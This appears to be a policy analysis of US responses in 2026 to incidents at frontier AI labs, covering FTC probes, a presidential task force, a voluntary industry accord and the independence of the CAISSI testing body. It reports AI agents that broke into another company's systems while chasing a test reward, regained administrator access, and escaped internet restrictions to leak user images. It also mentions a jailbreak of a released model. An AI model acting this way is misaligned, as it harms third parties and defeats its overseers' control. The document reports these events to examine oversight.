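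The request for marketing materials suggests the agency could argue that a lab misled customers about how securely it contained dangerous models. A case based on the attack alone would be harder, because the agency might struggle to show harm to consumers. The direct victim was another business, and OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR. The FTC may only want METR's evidence. But outside researchers could become less willing to examine a lab's accidents if doing so brings them legal bills, and METR's report is the main independent source on this accident.

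By early November the FTC had not announced any action against either lab. Such investigations often last for years, so the lack of an announcement is little indication of how strong its evidence is.

### The White House task force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began when Trump created it, its recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027.

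Anthropic's visa applications prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On 9 October, the task force announced that all AI companies had to report and repair security incidents, and described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

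Eight days later Clayton cited the visa incident as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory and that the October announcement was probably closer to a strong request, unlike the reporting deadlines in California's SB 53, which carry penalties. A lab would still be taking a risk by ignoring the announcement, because members of the task force, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, have legal powers of their own.

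Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. The Commerce Department, which had acted quickly against Fable 5, does not appear in public accounts of the response to the break-ins.

### What the labs stopped on their own

No agency is publicly known to have ordered the labs' most disruptive responses. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main one. Axios reported that in August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. This was a sensible place to start because the agents had been pursuing that kind of reward.

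OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, presented a similar danger. On 19 July, agents running on a related model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's test infrastructure. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber abilities, the highest in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited group of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

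The incidents continued despite these steps. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions in September and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests.

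Anthropic announced in late August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their labs' pauses while calling for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

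OpenAI says its September pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, which is plausible because rivals could keep training. But a lab that sets its own pause also decides when to end it, and at the start of December outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's was still in force.

### Why the jailbreak led to an order and the break-ins to inquiries

This is partly because export controls are well suited to stopping people from using a product. Fable 5 was on the market when Amazon reported the jailbreak. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not for sale, and the attack was over before officials could have known who was responsible. Courts and consumer protection agencies are better suited to dealing with harm that has already happened.

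At a panel in October, lawyers discussed negligence, product liability and the FTC's rules as possible grounds for legal action. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," said Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026). Criminal charges would be harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove a particular state of mind. Ferguson has rejected the defence that an AI system acted by itself, and compares agents to tools that carry out instructions. That comparison helps a case against a developer, but it fits the facts only loosely, because OpenAI had told its agents to solve a test, not to attack another company.

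On 29 September a legal group sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order barring its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that the state of California also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards.

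Legal fit cannot explain everything, however, because Lutnick issued the order against Fable 5 even though it was legally doubtful. The deemed export rule would arguably have given him a better case for barring OpenAI's foreign employees from the company's internal model. Such an order would have disrupted the lab's research but could not have undone the attack.

Foreign access is a more convincing reason for the different treatment. Before the Fable 5 order, officials suspected that a South Korean partner of Anthropic had links to China, and anyone abroad could have tried the jailbreak. No foreign group is known to have obtained OpenAI's internal model. This distinction makes sense if the government's main fear is that an adversary will obtain an American model, but it leaves out the danger that the model itself will do the damage, as happened in July.

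OpenAI also had better relations with the administration. It had supported Trump's June order and accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic was suing the government. But when Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July, it did not receive another export order, and it later faced the same FTC investigation as OpenAI. Hawley directed his inquiry at OpenAI. Politics may have made officials harsher in June, but it does not explain why they treated both labs' break-ins more mildly than one lab's jailbreak.

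The labs' own conduct probably mattered more. The government's side had blamed the Fable 5 order on Anthropic's failure to act. By the time OpenAI disclosed the attack, it had stopped the test and begun repairs, so an emergency order would have added little. That was a good reason not to issue one in July, but it was weaker by September, when agents were still escaping after two months of promised fixes.

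The government also had no established way to supervise tests inside a lab. The voluntary review in Trump's June order applies only when a lab plans to release a model. No release was planned for the model behind most of the attack, so a lab could have followed the order in full and kept running the model without telling the government.

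## The dispute over a permanent federal regulator

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for stronger outside control of frontier AI, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, and Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down together. Trump rejected new regulation and had six companies sign a voluntary accord instead.

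### The labs' requests

In July, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. A copy of the public list saved on 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,200, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

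The employees wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown if one became necessary, because no company or country can slow the field alone. They did not ask for a pause. A slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was complying, since a lab that slowed down while its rivals secretly continued would only fall behind.

OpenAI's proposals were mainly about domestic law, and by June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. It argues that these requirements depend on earlier steps the blueprint does not spell out. For example,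 an auditor cannot pass or fail a lab until someone has decided what counts as passing.

On 9 September, two weeks after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company also had a commercial interest in national rules, because it had been asking for relief from differing state laws since 2025.

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. He proposed that labs embed third-party evaluators, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

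The summer's break-ins began during training and internal tests. Embedded evaluators could watch a model at those stages, while Trump's June order provides only for a review before release. But a lab that invites evaluators can also restrict what they see or end the arrangement, so Anthropic's commitment was not a substitute for a legal duty.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts and told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over." His main argument was about China. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote on Truth Social the same day, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times.

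### The plan for an industry-funded regulator

Trump had already turned down a more specific proposal. Demis Hassabis of the AI lab Google DeepMind had been pitching White House officials on an industry-funded body that would set standards and prevent harm. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms.

Few details of the White House plan are public, but Hassabis had described a similar standards body in July. Labs would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and he suggested submission could later become mandatory. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and agents' attempts to get around their safeguards, with updates every quarter. The review would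 apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less advanced models from start-ups or universities.

Industry funding would let such a body pay salaries closer to those of the labs it examines, but its examiners would then depend on those labs for money. FINRA manages this problem partly through supervision by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can also fine or expel firms, which matters because federal law requires most brokers to join. A president could not create an equivalent by executive order, because only Congress could make membership compulsory. Until it did, a lab could avoid the body's rules by not joining.

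Many executives supported the idea. Inside the administration, the most likely supporters were Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, who had long pushed for more scrutiny than Sacks wanted, but the *Journal* did not report who backed this plan. By September, officials were meeting almost daily about possible guardrails and had brought in health officials to discuss biological weapons.

Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk spoke separately to Trump against the plan. They asked who would choose the body's members and warned that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

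The three men's concern was reasonable, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work at a few labs, and a body that recruited from those labs could write rules that suited the labs' methods. A founding law could reduce this risk by reserving seats for smaller developers and the public and by requiring a government agency to approve the rules. But the critics had commercial interests too. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the three labs the critics named, and Nvidia sells chips to labs that are racing each other to build data centres.

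Musk's opposition may be consistent with his praise for Amodei two days before Trump's statement. He may have accepted that the industry should slow down but not wanted his competitors to run the regulator.

The critics' direct access to Trump mattered more than political donations. Some officials told executives that it was hard to build a consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives kept calling the President themselves. Donations do not easily explain the outcome, because companies on both sides of the dispute had given generously. OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's side, Huang had contributed to the new White House ballroom, and Meta had made similar pledges.

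### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Vance said that week that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. Sacks had made a similar charge a year earlier, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

Amodei had answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and Hassabis's plan had a similar one. These exemptions largely address the concern about start-ups, but not the complaint from Meta and xAI, which are large companies that would have to follow the rules.

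Sacks preferred to rely on existing law. At a Politico event on 16 September, he said that product liability and anti-fraud measures were largely sufficient for now, and that it was the companies' responsibility "to maintain control of their products". Liability gives labs a reason to be careful without requiring officials to write technical rules, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. Product liability also may not cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

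Antitrust law would normally forbid Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from privately agreeing to slow progress by delaying their next models, because that would restrict competition. They would probably need a waiver from Congress or an agreement supervised by the government. A waiver would strengthen the charge of regulatory capture, because an agreement to slow down protects whichever companies are ahead when it begins.

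Lawmakers could limit that danger with a narrow waiver, which could let labs share information about incidents and agree on which test results should trigger a pause, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act similarly gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Even with such limits, a lab that had fallen behind could fairly object to a pause that kept it behind.

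### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence": Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft both resell frontier models and develop their own.

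National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* goes through the text clause by clause. The accord describes four layers of "controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the risk that a model will break into computer systems.
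- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third and fourth layers could help when managers underestimate early warnings, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. A board committee with its own source of information would be more likely to notice the danger, and its members would be less involved in decisions about launch dates.

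The accord leaves most practical questions open. It does not set qualifications for auditors, define their independence, specify what they should test or require companies to publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord also does not specify what directors should do if an auditor reports a serious danger and management wants to release the model anyway.

AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and nobody has the job of supervising those auditors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress decided in 2002 that this was not safe without supervision. It created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish poor work.

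### What happens if a company ignores the accord

The signatories promised very little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out that the companies only "believe" each developer "should" adopt the four layers. The official's team struck out such words when negotiating agreements, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

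Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, so a company that ignored all four layers would face no direct legal consequence.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord could still have some force, because the FTC may be able to punish companies that break public promises. The libertarian think tank describes the four layers as things the labs "must" do, but the accord only says what companies should do, which is a weak basis for a deception case. The FTC would have a stronger case if a lab advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place.

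The accord could also matter in a negligence lawsuit. If a lab without an outside auditor caused serious damage, the victim's lawyers could show the court that six leading companies had agreed that every frontier developer should have one. This might count against a company that never signed, such as Microsoft, though establishing that would take years of litigation.

The Cato Institute supports the accord mainly because it is flexible. Labs can change their controls as the technology develops and choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But the think tank objects that the accord puts no limits on the government. A lab that passes its audit has no assurance that officials will leave its model alone, and the Commerce Department could still use export controls against the model, as it did against Fable 5.

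### How the accord compares with the labs' proposals

Several of the accord's ideas came from the labs' earlier proposals, but the accord omits the parts that would have bound the labs. The table compares the accord with those proposals.

| | White House accord | What labs had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An auditor that each company chooses | OpenAI: third-party audits under a federal framework. Anthropic: evaluators working inside labs. Hassabis: review by a standards body before release |
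| Publication | No requirement | OpenAI: transparency reports that outsiders can compare |
| Power to stop a release | None | Anthropic: a government power to block unsafe releases |
| Pace of development | No limit | Anthropic: coordination between companies and governments |
| Consequence of ignoring it | No penalty | OpenAI: mandatory rules and a procurement gate |

The accord was also less detailed than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, which included public reports on what models could and could not do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does put new emphasis on boards and auditors, and it says "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This sentence let Amodei and Brockman sign without giving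 up their companies' requests for legislation, and let Zuckerberg and Huang sign without agreeing to any.

Signing had few downsides for the labs, and refusing would have embarrassed the President at his own event. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic thought the accord was sufficient. At the end of November, the leaders of both companies were still calling for stricter rules.

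Bank regulators were meanwhile using their existing powers. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-led attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The requirement protects possible victims, which is worth doing whoever builds the models, but it gives no one authority over the labs.

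### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

At the time of the accord, Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or how it would work. On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton instead.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in Trump's second term, and took office as director of national intelligence in August 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he led it. The SEC also oversees FINRA, which is funded by the industry it regulates, so Clayton knows how that kind of regulator works.

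In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he had already rejected a pause and called super intelligence "a national security issue". He argued that consumer protection law, product liability law and agencies such as the Justice Department could deal with harm from AI. He also said the government would promote the technology and its safety together, as it had done with aviation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

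Clayton's aviation example fits poorly with the view that existing law is enough. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers on it, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous. No agency has comparable powers over frontier models. Clayton's other example, the SEC, also relies on mandatory disclosure and independently audited accounts. Both examples show that an industry can grow under a strong regulator, which is closer to what the labs were arguing.

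The force's charter makes a proposal for a new regulator less likely. Under the charter, members are to address AI threats without overregulating and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to the *Journal*'s account in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Emil Michael, one of the force's leaders, wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's section 3252 designation of Anthropic, so the company might reasonably doubt that he would be neutral about its models.

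The force reports to Trump and Wiles. Sacks and Huang still advise the President, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so Clayton's recommendations could meet the same resistance as the plan for an industry-funded body.

### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The government already had a testing body in CAISI, but the White House had been limiting its independence for months. In April, the White House asked CAISI's new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only a few days into the job. Some officials thought the cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

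In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's order on voluntary review. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's powers. Accounts differ on how much work the centre could still do. Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos and unable to communicate with other agencies. The *Journal* reported that staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with the rest of the government. They were testing GPT-5.6 by early July, so any complete stop must have been temporary.

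The centre's latest name comes from Trump's dislike of the phrase "artificial intelligence". Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that, on the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

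On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Trump fired Cairncross about six weeks after The Information's report.

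The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article, which La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and roughly what Anthropic's sales brought in every 80 minutes in the third quarter.

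### Why a testing body needs independence

A testing body is useful because people can trust its results even when they are inconvenient. If CAISSI's staff depend on the White House for their jobs and assignments, officials could soften a finding that would embarrass a company they favour, or exaggerate the danger of a model from a company they dislike. Even if nobody interfered, other labs, courts and foreign governments would have more reason to suspect that someone had.

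In the Fable 5 dispute, a published government test could have settled much of the argument over the jailbreak's severity. Instead, the public learned from Anthropic what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable verdict. If CAISI had disagreed with that account, it could not have published an assessment to correct it.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, so a buyer can compare two cars without trusting either manufacturer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that such consequential decisions about AI "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

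A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to move CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This has some support, since in June two White House offices and Lutnick all asked OpenAI for a say over GPT-5.6. When asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer the specific questions and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

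Some people outside the administration also see advantages in the move, since a small unit that the President's staff rely on may get more attention and money. CAISI also never had the independence of a court, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, led by a secretary whom the President can dismiss at any time, and its own directors had no protection from dismissal.

The White House could solve the coordination problem without taking charge of the testers. It could keep decisions about export controls or early access, while letting CAISI's scientists reach their own findings and publish what they safely could. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a precedent from encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that brought a product under export control but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar rule for AI would let labs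 know which abilities trigger a review without revealing the tests to attackers.

Government testers will also have to change how they work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only an agent's final answer. An agent asked to book a flight might reserve the right seat but make a serious mistake along the way, and a tester would have to examine every step to find it. A centre with few staff and no permanent leader will struggle to do this for several labs at once.

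### Bills in Congress at the end of 2026

Congress could give the testing body its own legal powers and protect its leaders, but it had not done so by the start of December. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills that, in late November, proposed mandatory audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend a dangerous system. None had become law. One, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident, so the information could not stay within the executive branch.

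For now, the clearest legal duty to hire an outside auditor is in Illinois, where annual audits of frontier developers begin in 2028.
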